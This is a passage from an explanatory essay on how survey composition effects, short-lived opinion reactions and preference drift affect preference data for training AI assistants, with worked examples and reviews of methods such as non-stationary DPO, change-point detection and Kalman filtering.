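The individual records are consistent with this. Of the 12,425 people who answered in both the week before the debate and the week after, only about 3% (weighted) changed their answer. About 0.5% switched from Obama to Romney and 0.2% from Romney to Obama. The most common change was from Obama to undecided or another candidate.

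A separate panel run by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, provides a check that does not depend on the weighting. RAND paid its 3,666 members two dollars per interview, and about 80% responded each time, so the mix of respondents could not change much. Obama's share of the two-party vote in that panel never fell below 51%. The lowest Xbox estimate was 50%, while Pew's polls showed a drop from 55% to 48%.

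### Objections and later elections

The correction requires a baseline characteristic of each person that the event could not have changed. If people's stated party always matched their current choice of candidate, weighting by current party would produce a flat line however much opinion changed. The Xbox panel avoided this problem because its members stated their party before the debate. Gelman and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only first interviews, in which people gave their party and voting intention at the same time, and found nearly the same trend. At least in 2012, party identification seems to have been steady enough for weighting to work even when party was recorded in the same interview as voting intention.

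Pollsters also need to know how common each baseline attitude is in the population, and the census does not record party identification. In the Xbox data, the choice of benchmark affected Obama's estimated lead more than the size of the swing, because people in different parties shifted by similar amounts. Benchmarks have since become easier to find. According to SSRS, a polling company, organizations such as Pew have launched surveys to measure party identification since the polling errors of 2020.

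Another objection is that a Democrat too discouraged to answer a poll may also be too discouraged to vote, so the raw polls would be a good guide to the result. Gelman and colleagues consider this speculative, since Democrats were answering polls as often as before by the third debate. But the mix of people who vote also changes between elections, and Pew Research Center's *How Changes in Turnout and Vote Choice Powered Trump's Victory in 2024* uses a panel to separate people who switched sides from people who started or stopped voting. The objection matters less for an AI assistant, because someone who skips the question this hour may still use the assistant.

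The most serious difficulty is that people in the same cell can differ in ways that affect whether they answer. *Struggles with surveying nonvoters and young voters*, a post on a statistics blog, argues that weighting by past vote is not enough if politically engaged people are more likely to respond and more likely to favor one side. In *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, Metrick and Wang (2026) measured the size of such errors in the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans. Their MRP model used demographics and how each district had voted, but not how each respondent had voted. It underestimated the Republican share of the two-party vote by 16 to 18 points on average in both 2020 and 2024.

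Much of this error was stable from 2020 to 2024. Metrick and Wang estimated a correction from the 2020 results and applied it unchanged to 2024. With the correction, the actual result fell within the 95% range in 98.2% of districts. The corrected estimates were still about 1.6 points too low for Republicans on average, because the bias had shifted since 2020. A developer measuring preferences about AI has no equivalent of election results for estimating the bias, and a news event can create a new bias within hours.

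A larger sample does not solve this. Using the same survey, Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, calculated what size of random sample would produce errors as large as the survey's errors in estimating Donald Trump's vote. The equivalent random samples had between 12 and 22 people per state, although the actual samples ranged from 85 to 4,222. California's 4,035 respondents gave an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 13 would.

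Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, take the objection to its limit by assuming nothing about the people who don't respond. If 10% of people respond and 55% of them choose A, the true share could be anywhere from 5.5%, if everyone else prefers B, to 95.5%, if everyone else prefers A. This range shows how heavily a poll's estimate depends on assumptions about nonrespondents, but it is too pessimistic as a guide to practice, because corrections based on past elections predict later ones fairly well.

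Mystery Pollster's *Another 'Phantom Swing'?* (2019) gives more recent evidence of a short-lived composition effect, from SurveyMonkey's weekly polls. After the Senate hearing of September 27, 2018, at which Christine Blasey Ford accused the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh of sexual assault, President Trump's approval rating rose from about 44% to 47%, stayed there for two weeks and then fell. The share of Republicans in the sample also rose by three points, while approval within each party hardly changed.

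SurveyMonkey asked about Trump at the start of every survey, so it could see who gave up partway through. The completion rate among people who approved of him rose from 75.3% to 78.8%. If everyone else's rate had stayed the same, that increase would account for only about one of the three points. The rest would have to come from changes in who opened the survey, which the completion rate doesn't measure. Mystery Pollster warns against explaining away every new trend this way, because the known cases in 2012, 2016 and 2018 all followed events that dominated the news for days or weeks.

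For most of this evidence, researchers had to infer who was missing by looking at the people who answered. *Reluctant Republicans?* (2022) is more direct because it uses information about the people who refused. In telephone polls in 12 states before the 2020 election, Democrats were three percentage points more likely to cooperate than Republicans and six points more likely than independents, even after the researchers accounted for characteristics such as age.

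### Splitting the panel's 14 points

Suppose the hourly panel draws on two groups of equal size. In normal hours, 80% of the first group and 30% of the second choose A, and 10% of each group respond when invited, so A gets 55% of the answers overall. The developer keeps sending invitations until 1,000 people have answered.

When the story breaks, members of the first group become less willing to take part, and their response rate falls to 6%. The thousand respondents now include 375 people from the first group and 625 from the second. Even if nobody has changed their mind, the measured share for A is

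(6 × 80% + 10 × 30%) / 16 = 48.75%.

The composition effect alone moves the panel's majority from A to B. If support for A also falls by 7.75 points within each group, to 72.25% and 22.25%, the measured share is 41%. The true share is the average of the two groups, or 47.25%. Of the 14-point drop in the measured share, 7.75 points come from changes of opinion and 6.25 from the composition effect.

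| What happens | First group's response rate | Measured share for A | True share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hour | 10% | 55% | 55% |
| Fewer of the first group answer | 6% | 48.75% | 55% |
| The same, and opinion also falls | 6% | 41% | 47.25% |
| Far fewer of the first group answer | 2.8% | 41% | 55% |
| Opinion falls, response is steady | 10% | 41% | 41% |

The reading is 41% in each of the last three rows. To tell them apart, the developer needs to know which group each respondent belonged to before the story. Post-stratification then gives each group half the total weight and estimates the true figure with a typical chance error of about 1.4 points. Without the correction, the 1,000 answers are about as accurate as a random sample of 60 people.

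With the correction, an assistant that follows each hour's majority would still switch to B while A's true share is 47.25%, and would be right to. But when the developer pools six normal hours with the six hours after the story, A's share is 51.1% instead of 48%, so A wins and the assistant does not stay on B. In the idealized form of RLHF with β = 10, the trained model gives A 61% of the time instead of 31%.

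The correction can also fail when response rates differ within a group. Suppose nobody changes their mind, but in the first group people who prefer A become half as likely to respond as people who prefer B. That group's measured share drops from 80% to 67%, and the corrected total is 48%. The best protection is to define groups by people's own earlier answers to the same question or a closely related one. Party membership may be a poor substitute for those answers in a panel about a sensitive question.

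The split between composition and opinion is hypothetical, and the 2012 debate is only a rough guide to the actual split. Most American voters had firm party loyalties and had known both candidates for months. People have less settled views on how an AI assistant should answer a sensitive question, so a larger share of the measured change could well be real.

### Feedback buttons and annotator pools

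A thumbs-up button resembles the Xbox poll in that people use it only if they feel like it. There is little public evidence on which users press these buttons, or on whether different users press them after a news event. The possible error is easy to calculate, though. If r_A and r_B are the response rates of people who prefer A and people who prefer B, then

measured odds of A = true odds of A × (r_A / r_B).

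If 40% of users like an answer, but satisfied users are twice as likely to press a button as dissatisfied ones, 57% of the presses will be thumbs-up. If this difference in response rates is constant, it distorts every hour equally and may not matter when a developer compares one hour with another, but if it appears when a news story breaks, it looks exactly like a change of opinion.

A reward model cannot distinguish a change in who responds from a change in what people prefer. Taking logarithms of the formula shows that a difference in response rates adds ln(r_A / r_B) to the Bradley–Terry score gap. In the second row of the table, 7.1% of people who prefer A respond, compared with 9.1% of people who prefer B, which lowers the score gap by 0.25, from 0.20 to −0.05.

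A company that runs a chatbot has some advantages over a pollster. It knows who saw an answer without rating it, and it may have months of earlier ratings from the same account. It could group users by their ratings before the story and check whether some groups have started rating more often. This is impossible for people who are not logged in or have never rated anything.

Paid annotators usually have to answer every item in a batch, so they are less likely to skip one that upsets them. But the group can still change when a contractor recruits in a new country, workers leave or a project moves to another team. Little is known publicly about how often this happens in preference data collection. If a developer records an anonymous identifier for each annotator and keeps some annotators from batch to batch, it can compare their answers over time. A change that appears in the full batch but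 not among the returning annotators is probably a composition effect.

### How large real reactions are and how long they last

Some events do change opinion a lot. In 1970, the political scientist John Mueller described how Americans tend to support the president during an international crisis, which researchers call a rally effect. George W. Bush's approval rating in Gallup polls was 51% just before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and 90% less than two weeks after them. A rise that large is hard to attribute mainly to changes in who answered the polls. His rating took more than a year to fall back to around 60%.

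Most political messages have much smaller and briefer effects. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment run with the Texas governor's reelection campaign in 2006. Researchers randomly chose when the campaign's television ads started in 18 media markets and interviewed about 1,000 voters a day. A summary by the research center J-PAL, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, reports that the ads improved the governor's standing by 4.73 percentage points in the week they aired, and that a week later the effect was −0.17 points, which is close to zero.

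In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) linked advertising records to surveys to estimate how quickly the effect of political advertisements decays. In the 2000 presidential election, the effect had a half-life of about four days, though a small part lasted at least six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor and Congress, the half-life was one to two days, and they found no measurable long-run effect.

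They explain the pattern by distinguishing two ways of forming an opinion. Some people update an overall judgment when they receive a message, and remember the judgment after forgetting the message. Most don't think about political messages that carefully and answer questions from whatever they can recall, so a message affects their answers for about as long as they remember it. This fits Zaller's account of people answering from the considerations on their mind, which the news temporarily changes.

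Suppose the hourly panel's real drop of 7.75 points faded at these rates. B would have a true majority until the drop shrank to five points, which would take about two and a half days with a half-life of four days, or about 15 hours with a half-life of one day. The panel returned to normal after six hours, faster than the half-lives from any of these studies imply. But none of the studies measured opinion by the hour, so they could not have detected a reaction that lasted only an afternoon.

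The effects of other messages last longer. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that reading an opinion piece shifted people's views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the effect lasted at least a month. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) tested short articles and video clips about legalizing marijuana and breaking up technology companies, and found that some effects lasted about a week. In both studies, the researchers made sure that people saw the material, and people had less fixed views on the issues than on presidential candidates.

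*Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) provides the clearest contrast between passing and lasting change. Canvassers in Florida visited voters at home and, in conversations of about ten minutes, asked them to recall being judged for being different and to connect this to the experiences of transgender people. A comparison group talked about recycling instead. Of the 501 people who came to the door, those who had the first conversation rated transgender people about ten points more warmly on a 100-point scale and remained more accepting three months later.

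Six weeks after the visits, the researchers showed everyone an advertisement attacking a law against discrimination. Support for the law fell immediately in both groups. By the three-month survey it had recovered, and the difference in support that the conversations had produced between the groups remained. The researchers suspect this effect lasted because the conversations made people think actively, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

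Conversations are not always so effective. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* combines 49 field experiments and finds an average effect of zero on which candidate people choose. In the rare cases where campaigns persuaded voters long before election day, the effect decayed. How long a reaction lasts therefore depends on the issue and on how people encountered it, so a developer cannot assume a single half-life for every news story.

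### When the policy changes and the preference does not

People can also react to what the government or the developer has just done. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed the thermostatic model in 1995 to explain why the American public's demand for more spending tends to fall after spending rises. In the model, people have a preferred level of a policy, P*, and compare it with the current level, P. Their answer to "more or less?" depends on the difference:

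R = P* − P.

If people want an assistant's level of detail to be 6 on a ten-point scale and it is currently 4, they ask for more. If the developer then raises it to 7, they ask for less, even though their preferred level is still 6.

A training system that treats "more detail" as a fixed preference would keep adding detail after people had enough. One that recorded the assistant's setting each time someone responded could recover the stable underlying preference. Asking people to choose between two complete answers, as the hourly panel does, reduces this problem because the options stay the same, but people may still judge an answer against what they are used to.

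### Opinion about AI since ChatGPT

Surveys about AI show one large shift that has not faded. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of American adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In the next three years it was 51%, 50% and 52%. Ipsos (2026), which polls people in 32 countries, similarly reports little change since a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave study in Switzerland, found that people became less accepting of AI while the share of Swiss news articles mentioning it tripled.

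A stable level does not prove that people changed their minds permanently. Hill and colleagues point out that short-lived effects can look permanent if the messages keep coming. With a half-life of four days, news that added about 2.2 points of concern every day would hold the total 14 points above its old level indefinitely. In that case, concern would fall if AI left the headlines, but it has not left them since 2023, so this prediction has not been tested.

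Reactions to particular AI stories are harder to trace. In September 2026, a Reuters headline described American anxiety about AI as at a new high, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans polled called the risks very serious. Pew's survey that June had shown almost no increase since 2023. Opinion may have moved over the summer, but the surveys also asked different questions. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds that wording affects the figures considerably, partly because many people choose a middle answer when they can. Negative views still outnumber positive ones in all five.

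Because opinion differs between parties, a change in who answers could also move the total. Showing the effect of a single story would require asking the same people the same question shortly before and after it. Even the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which repeats its questions more often than Pew does, has two survey waves about three months apart. No public panel appears to measure opinion about AI often enough to show a reaction lasting hours or days.

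### When a reaction is learning

Suppose a member of the hourly panel thinks there is a 20% chance that detailed answers to the sensitive question are dangerous, and would prefer the referral if the chance were above 40%. Then a news story reports that someone was harmed after following a detailed answer. If she judges that such a story is four times as likely to appear when the answers are dangerous as when they are safe, Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. She now thinks the chance is 50% and switches to the referral. Her preference has changed within minutes although her values are the same, so discarding her new answer as volatility would lose information.

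A reaction that fades was not necessarily a mistake. If the newspaper retracts the story two days later, she should return to A, and her record will look the same as that of someone who was briefly upset. A reaction can also fade because people have forgotten a good reason, and then the answer they gave during the reaction was better informed. A false story that nobody corrects can produce a lasting change.

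A predictable reversal is a better sign of overreaction. Someone who uses evidence correctly cannot expect their belief to move back, because they would already have accounted for any reason for it to move back. If alarming stories regularly push a panel eight points toward B, and six of those points regularly disappear within a week without new information, the initial reaction was too strong on average. This test applies to beliefs about facts that stay the same. But during a real emergency, people may want a referral for a few hours because it is more useful then, and they can sensibly expect to want the detailed answer again afterward.

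On a later, quiet day, a developer could check for learning by giving a random half of the panel a plain summary of what the story established. If they moved toward B about as much as the panel did on the day of the story, the facts would probably explain the real part of the drop. If they hardly moved, the more likely cause would be the alarm of the moment or the amount of coverage. The developer would have to separately analyze people who already knew the story, since they would learn nothing new from the summary.

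## How much weight to give older answers

After correcting the hourly panel for who answered, the developer still has to decide how much weight to give answers from the hours of the news story compared with earlier ones. If all hours count equally, the assistant may keep giving the referral (B) after most people want the detailed answer (A) again. If only the latest hour counts, the assistant changes its response with every news story. Most methods for learning preferences that change over time fall between these extremes, counting older answers but giving them less weight.

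### Windows and discounts

A sliding window counts the answers from the last few hours equally and discards everything older. Suppose the developer uses a 12-hour window, and the assistant chooses each hour's answer using the estimate from the end of the previous hour. After five hours of the story, the estimate falls below 50% and the assistant switches to B. It switches back only after eight normal hours, because the story's answers keep their full weight until they leave the window.

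Exponential discounting reduces the weight gradually. Each hour, the developer multiplies the weight of every earlier answer by a data discount, γ, which lies between 0 and 1. With the same number of answers every hour, this amounts to updating a running estimate:

new estimate = γ × old estimate + (1 − γ) × latest share.

An answer loses half its weight in about 6.6 hours if γ is 0.9 and about 69 hours if γ is 0.99. *Exponential Smoothing*, a paper on forecasting, interprets such formulas as splitting each forecast error into a permanent part and a temporary part. With γ = 0.9, the estimate moves by a tenth of every forecast error, whatever caused the error.

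A higher γ also makes the estimate more precise, because more answers contribute to it. If each hour's answers come from a new random sample, a discounted estimate has the same chance error as an ordinary average of

(1 + γ) / (1 − γ)

hourly batches. That is 19 batches for γ = 0.9 and 199 for γ = 0.99.

### Speed and stability on the hourly panel

Before the story, the estimate is 55%. After six hours in which 41% choose A, an estimate with γ = 0.9 has fallen to

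55 − 14 × (1 − 0.9⁶) = 48.4%,

so the assistant switches to B. With γ = 0.99 the estimate falls only to 54.2%, and the assistant keeps giving A.

Post-stratification reduces the drop from 14 points to 7.75, and the estimate with γ = 0.9 then stays at 51.4%. But if this corrected drop were permanent, 47.25% of people would want A, and the assistant should switch to B. The slower estimate would then take more than four days to fall below 50%.

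| Method | Equivalent hourly batches | Estimate after the story, uncorrected | Estimate after the story, corrected | Hours to register a permanent corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest hour only | 1 | 41% | 47.25% | 1 |
| γ = 0.9 | 19 | 48.4% | 51.4% | 10 |
| 19-hour window | 19 | 50.6% | 52.6% | 13 |
| γ = 0.95 | 39 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 21 |
| γ = 0.99 | 199 | 54.2% | 54.5% | 104 |

The advantage of a high γ is that the estimate barely moves during a short-lived story, but for the same reason it takes a long time to register a lasting change. Chance error is not a good reason to choose the slowest method here. It is typically 0.36 points with γ = 0.9 and 0.11 points with γ = 0.99, both much smaller than A's normal margin of five points above half.

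The faster estimate does not even follow the story well. With γ = 0.9 and no correction, the assistant gives B for four hours, but only one of them falls during the story. The other three come afterward, when 55% of people want A again.

Which γ is better depends on how often each kind of change happens. Suppose all 14 points are real, and the developer wants to ignore passing changes and follow lasting ones. With γ = 0.9, the assistant gives the wrong answer for four hours per passing change and five hours per lasting change. With γ = 0.99, it gives no wrong answers for passing changes but is wrong for 44 hours per lasting change. So γ = 0.99 gives fewer hours of wrong answers if there are at least ten passing changes for every lasting one.

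If part of the drop is a composition effect, correcting for it can help more than adjusting γ. With the corrected figures and γ = 0.9, the assistant doesn't switch during the six-hour story but does switch 10 hours into a permanent drop. The margin is narrow, because a passing story that lasted 10 hours would also make it switch.

### Non-stationary DPO

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) applied discounting to language model training in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. Their method, NS-DPO, is a non-stationary version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

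NS-DPO starts from a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the scores can change over time:

P(A over B at time t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t)).

The developer wants the scores at the present time, T, but has only comparisons from earlier times. Son and colleagues fit the present scores to all the earlier comparisons and give the older ones less weight. Training minimizes

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t_i − 1) × log σ(r(a_i, T) − r(b_i, T)),

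where a_i is the answer that the annotator preferred in comparison i, b_i is the answer that the annotator rejected, and t_i is the time of the comparison. Comparisons from the latest time step, T − 1, have a weight of 1. With γ = 0.9, those from ten steps earlier have a weight of 0.35. As γ approaches 1, the loss becomes the ordinary one that ignores time.

Like ordinary DPO, the method calculates the scores from the language model itself:

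r(a, T) = τ × log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + constant.

Here π(a) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer a, and π_ref(a) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The constant is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the comparison. A larger τ keeps the trained model closer to the starting model.

On the hourly panel, which has only two answers, minimizing this loss reproduces the discounted shares in the table. Son and colleagues used τ = 0.1 for language models, which corresponds to β = 10 in the idealized form of RLHF. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, training it on the uncorrected data right after the story makes it give A 35% of the time with γ = 0.9 and 84% with γ = 0.99, compared with 88% in normal hours.

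### How much drift the theory allows

Son and colleagues do not assume that preferences change in any particular way. They assume only that the total change stays below a known limit, the drift budget B_T. If θ_t is the list of d numbers that describes the best model for the preferences at time t, the assumption is

Σ ‖θ_(t+1) − θ_t‖ ≤ B_T,

where the sum adds up the size of every step from the start of the data to the present. They then set

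γ = 1 − (B_T / (dT))^(1/2).

More drift means a lower γ and faster forgetting, while the same total drift spread over a longer period means a higher γ.

With this choice, they prove a limit on the model's regret, which is how far its expected score falls short of the best model's score under present preferences. For n comparisons, the limit is of order d × B_T^(1/2) × n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Four times as much drift doubles the limit. Halving the limit takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard methods that assume fixed preferences need only four times as many to halve theirs. The proof covers a simplified class of models whose scores are linear in d features, and it requires some data from every time step.

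The guarantee is weak if preferences never stop changing. If every week brings the same number of comparisons and the same amount of drift, B_T grows in proportion to n, and the upper limit on regret rises as data accumulate. The trained model may still perform well, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

Temporary changes cause a further problem because the budget adds up movement in both directions. A drop that reverses uses twice as much of the budget as an equal drop that lasts. All else equal, this makes 1 − γ about 1.4 times as large, so the model forgets faster, but a developer who wants to ignore temporary reactions needs it to forget more slowly.

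### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 100 time steps and 20 comparisons per step. The preferences shifted gradually in the middle third and then stayed constant. NS-DPO predicted preferences at step 101 with more than 80% accuracy for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, and clearly outperformed ordinary DPO. A sliding window also worked well, but it was more sensitive to its settings. The best window was 33 steps, which covered almost exactly the period after the shift. Longer windows included conflicting older preferences, and a 10-step window slowed down training.

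They then trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 on three kinds of simulated drift. In one, the training labels came from survey answers about global issues. The labels followed American opinion for the first third of the period, then shifted gradually to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion and stayed there. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with around 55% for methods that ignore time. Adding the time step to an ordinary DPO model's prompt made little difference.

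In the other two, reward models supplied the labels. For a sudden change, the researchers switched from one reward model to another partway through the data. When the two models disagreed on most comparisons and the switch came late, NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than the methods that ignore time. It did about as well as ordinary DPO when the models disagreed on 70% of comparisons or fewer, or when there was no switch. For a gradual change from a helpfulness score to a safety score, NS-DPO was more than 10 points more accurate.

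In all of these experiments, the researchers created the drift by switching reward models or interpolating between countries, rather than by observing people who changed their minds. For the country data, they kept only responses on which the two countries' probabilities differed by at least 0.2. In the tests with helpfulness and safety scores, they also set γ using the date of the change, which a developer would not know in advance.

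All of the simulated changes were lasting, too. The model always had to predict the final preferences, so faster forgetting could hardly hurt except by leaving too little data. The experiments are good evidence that discounting helps after a large and lasting change, but they do not test it on a reaction that fades.

### Choosing between options while preferences move

A dueling bandit system learns while in use by repeatedly choosing two options to compare and observing which one wins. If preferences are fixed, researchers can measure its regret against the best single option. *ANACONDA* (2022) explains why this measure fails when preferences change. If one option is best for the first half of the period and another for the second half, a system that never changes its choice may have low regret against any single option, although it is wrong half the time.

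Researchers therefore use dynamic regret, which compares each choice with the best option at that moment. In *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gupta (2021) proved that with K options, T rounds and S switches in preferences, an algorithm can keep dynamic regret to the order of √(SKT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round then shrinks over time only if switches become rarer. They also proved a limit for preferences that change continuously.

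During the story, 59% of the answers on the hourly panel favor B, so each hour in which the assistant gives A counts as a mistake under dynamic regret. A system that minimizes dynamic regret will therefore try to follow the story. Dynamic regret measures how well a system follows the current majority, so it cannot show whether doing so is a good idea.

### Detecting a break

Discounting reduces the weight of old answers at the same rate whether or not preferences have changed. Change-point detection instead estimates when preferences shifted and uses only the answers given since the last shift. *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates* (Han and Lee, 2024) develops such a method for Bradley–Terry data when the number and dates of the shifts are unknown.

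One method divides the data into segments with constant preferences, using the division that gives the shortest overall description of the data. Every extra segment needs its own scores, which lengthens the description, so a break is worthwhile only if the new scores fit the choices much better. The method located the breaks accurately in simulated data.

On the uncorrected hourly panel, the 14-point drop is about nine times the typical chance error for one hour, so almost any such method would detect the break after the first hour of the story. The assistant would switch to B an hour after the story began and switch back an hour after it ended.

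A larger penalty for each break can make the method ignore short interruptions. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) uses such a penalty to find long-term changes in how items group together in a ranking. But a penalty large enough to keep a six-hour story from counting as a separate segment also delays the detection of a lasting change.

### Separating the level from the disturbance

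Another approach is to model passing and lasting changes separately. The measured share is then the sum of three parts:

measured share = level + disturbance + sampling error.

The level is the lasting part of opinion, and it moves in small steps. The disturbance jumps when something happens, then shrinks each hour to a fraction φ of its previous size. If the effect of a story halves in a day, as Hill and colleagues found for some political advertisements, φ is about 0.97. Sampling error is independent from one hour to the next.

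Exponential discounting is the best method if there is no disturbance and the level takes random steps of a constant typical size. For the hourly panel, γ = 0.9 would then be right if lasting opinion typically moved by about 0.17 points an hour, or 2 points a week, and γ = 0.99 would be right if it typically moved by 0.2 points a week. A news story does not fit this description because it causes one large movement that may soon reverse.

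When the model includes all three parts, the standard fitting method, a Kalman filter, divides each surprise among them according to how much each usually varies. The sampling error for 1,000 people is known to be small, so the filter attributes almost none of the 14 points to chance. Dividing the rest between level and disturbance is much harder, because in the first hour a lasting drop looks exactly like a temporary one.

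Suppose nine out of ten earlier drops were temporary, and a temporary drop has a one-in-six chance of ending in any given hour. A new drop then has a 10% chance of lasting. If it is still there 12 hours later, the chance rises to about 50%. The initial 10% comes entirely from earlier stories, so a developer without a record of them would have to guess it.

No statistical method that uses only the panel's answers can avoid this limit. If the assistant keeps giving A throughout a six-hour drop, it must also keep giving A for the first six hours of a lasting drop of the same size, because the data are identical up to that point.

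Economic statisticians faced the same problem when COVID-19 lockdowns began. Eurostat's *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) distinguishes between an outlier that affects a single observation, a transitory change that fades, and a level shift that stays. Even a major economic change first appears as an outlier, and statisticians need more observations to reclassify it. The guidance therefore recommends treating the first crisis figure as at least an outlier and reconsidering as new figures arrive. Statisticians who already expect a lasting effect can model it as a level shift immediately.

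Eurostat also recommends combining statistical criteria with economic information. An AI developer could similarly check whether a newspaper has retracted the story, whether an emergency has a known end date, or how long people reacted to comparable stories. Without such information, the developer can only wait. Unlike a statistics office, which can revise its March figure in June, an assistant cannot take back the answers it gives in the meantime.

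### Keeping what has not changed

Giving an old answer less weight discounts everything it shows about a person, including preferences that have not changed. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, found that this can do more harm than good. He tried different rates of exponential decay on more than 100 million dated movie ratings by about half a million Netflix customers. Predictions of later ratings improved as he weakened the decay and were best with no decay.

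Netflix customers changed over time. In early 2004, the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. But many old preferences persisted, and old ratings also helped reveal patterns across customers and movies. So Koren kept all the ratings and let parts of the model vary over time, such as how generous each customer was and how well each movie was rated. According to Communications of the ACM, one component of the model captured the lasting signal and another detected passing noise. The model's predictions were better than any previously reported for the dataset.

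Older answers from the hourly panel can be discounted more heavily than Netflix's older ratings could, because 1,000 people answer the same question every hour. Most Netflix customers had rated only a tiny fraction of the 17,770 movies, so each old rating was valuable. A developer training a general assistant is closer to Netflix's position, since annotators compare answers to thousands of different prompts and few prompts get many comparisons.

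*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a newer method that is designed to discard only what it has learned about the parts of a preference that have changed. The system chooses one of several AI answers for a user and then receives the user's rating of it. If a user starts to prefer longer answers but still wants a formal tone, the system should relearn the preferred length but not the tone. When a prediction error is larger than usual for that user, the system lowers its confidence estimate for the combination of features involved in the error and keeps the rest of its estimates unchanged.

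PEARL scored 3 to 10 points higher on the chatbot ratings in PRISM than methods based on sliding windows or discounting. Under moderate drift, it scored 4 points higher than a system that kept learning but never tried uncertain answers to gain information. The two did about equally well when preferences were stable.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy used real ratings but simulated the drift by inverting all the ratings of some users, so that a user's favorite answers became their least favorite. This tests whether the system can find the users who have changed, more than whether it can find the one preference that a user has changed. PEARL also reacts to a shift within a single interaction, which helps when the change is lasting but hurts when someone is briefly upset.

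Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, separates what changes from what stays the same in another way. The method first uses a large dataset to learn a small set of reward components, which are scoring functions that capture the main ways in which people's preferences differ. Each person's preferences are then a weighted combination of these components:

person's score for an answer = w₁ × component 1 + w₂ × component 2 + …

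Later, a new group of people answers a small selection of the original questions. The developer keeps the components fixed and estimates only the new people's weights. Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a person's weights, so an update takes much less work than retraining. The resulting personal models form a jury, which ranks several possible answers and chooses one by an explicit voting rule.

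To keep the jury current, Freedman proposes a sliding window that removes people recruited too long ago. The distance between the jury's preferences and the present population's is at most the sum of three errors, which come from estimating people's weights, from having a limited number of jurors, and from using old jurors. The error from old jurors is at most

(window length − 1) × drift per time step / 2.

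If opinion moves by up to half a point an hour, a 12-hour window adds at most 2.75 points of error. A longer window includes answers from more jurors, but those answers are older on average, so a developer who knew how fast opinion drifts could calculate the best length.

The demonstration used simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, whose moral outlooks Freedman specified by hand. Juries from a single century chose the same answer under all four voting rules in seven out of nine cases, compared with one out of three for juries that mixed the centuries. These are few cases, but they suggest that the choice of voting rule matters more when a window includes people from before and after a change.

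Fixed components also limit what the system can learn from an event. If a news story made people care about something none of the components measured, changing the weights could not represent it, and the developer would have to learn new components.

### What dated votes show

No published method for training language models on changing preferences appears to have been tested on a real, dated shift in what people want. The closest evidence comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analyzes votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models. Visitors can choose the better answer, call it a tie, or say both are bad.

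The researchers analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise was 1.90 points a month when they compared each voter's votes with that voter's earlier ones, so a change in who was voting cannot explain the whole trend. The increase persisted when they accounted for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts.

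People had become harder to satisfy, but their preferences between the two models were much steadier. Among people who chose a winner in 2024, the share choosing the stronger model showed no trend. Over more than seven months, the change was between a fall of 1.9 points and a rise of 1.9 points.

An old "acceptable" label may therefore mean something different today, but an old comparison between two answers can remain as informative as a new one. In that case, giving old comparisons less weight would waste useful data. Nie and colleagues' analysis of dated batches at Meta also suggests this.

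For the labels that did drift, Chen and colleagues corrected for the drift instead of discounting older votes. They estimated how much harsher voters had become each month from votes on other pairs of unchanged models, then subtracted that amount. This reduced the average trend in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer can do the same by including some fixed answers in every batch of ratings.

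*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) deals with standards that drift on a much shorter time scale. In its experiments, people's standards shifted while they watched an AI system act and gave continuous feedback. The method assumes that a person's standard stays the same within a five-second window, so it compares ratings only within each window and turns them into preferences between pairs of actions. A slow change in how harshly someone rates then has little effect, and older comparisons remain usable.

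The Arena data show slow trends across many kinds of prompts, so they cannot rule out a sharp reaction to news on one sensitive question. There is a hint in the data that votes shift together over short periods. When Chen and colleagues allowed for anything that affected all votes in the same week, the uncertainty in their main estimate more than doubled.

### Whether the newest answer is the best target

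Son and colleagues treat present preferences as the most important, and note that future users will interact with a model trained on past preferences. The newest answers are the best evidence of what people want now, but a developer also needs to know what people will want while the model is in use.

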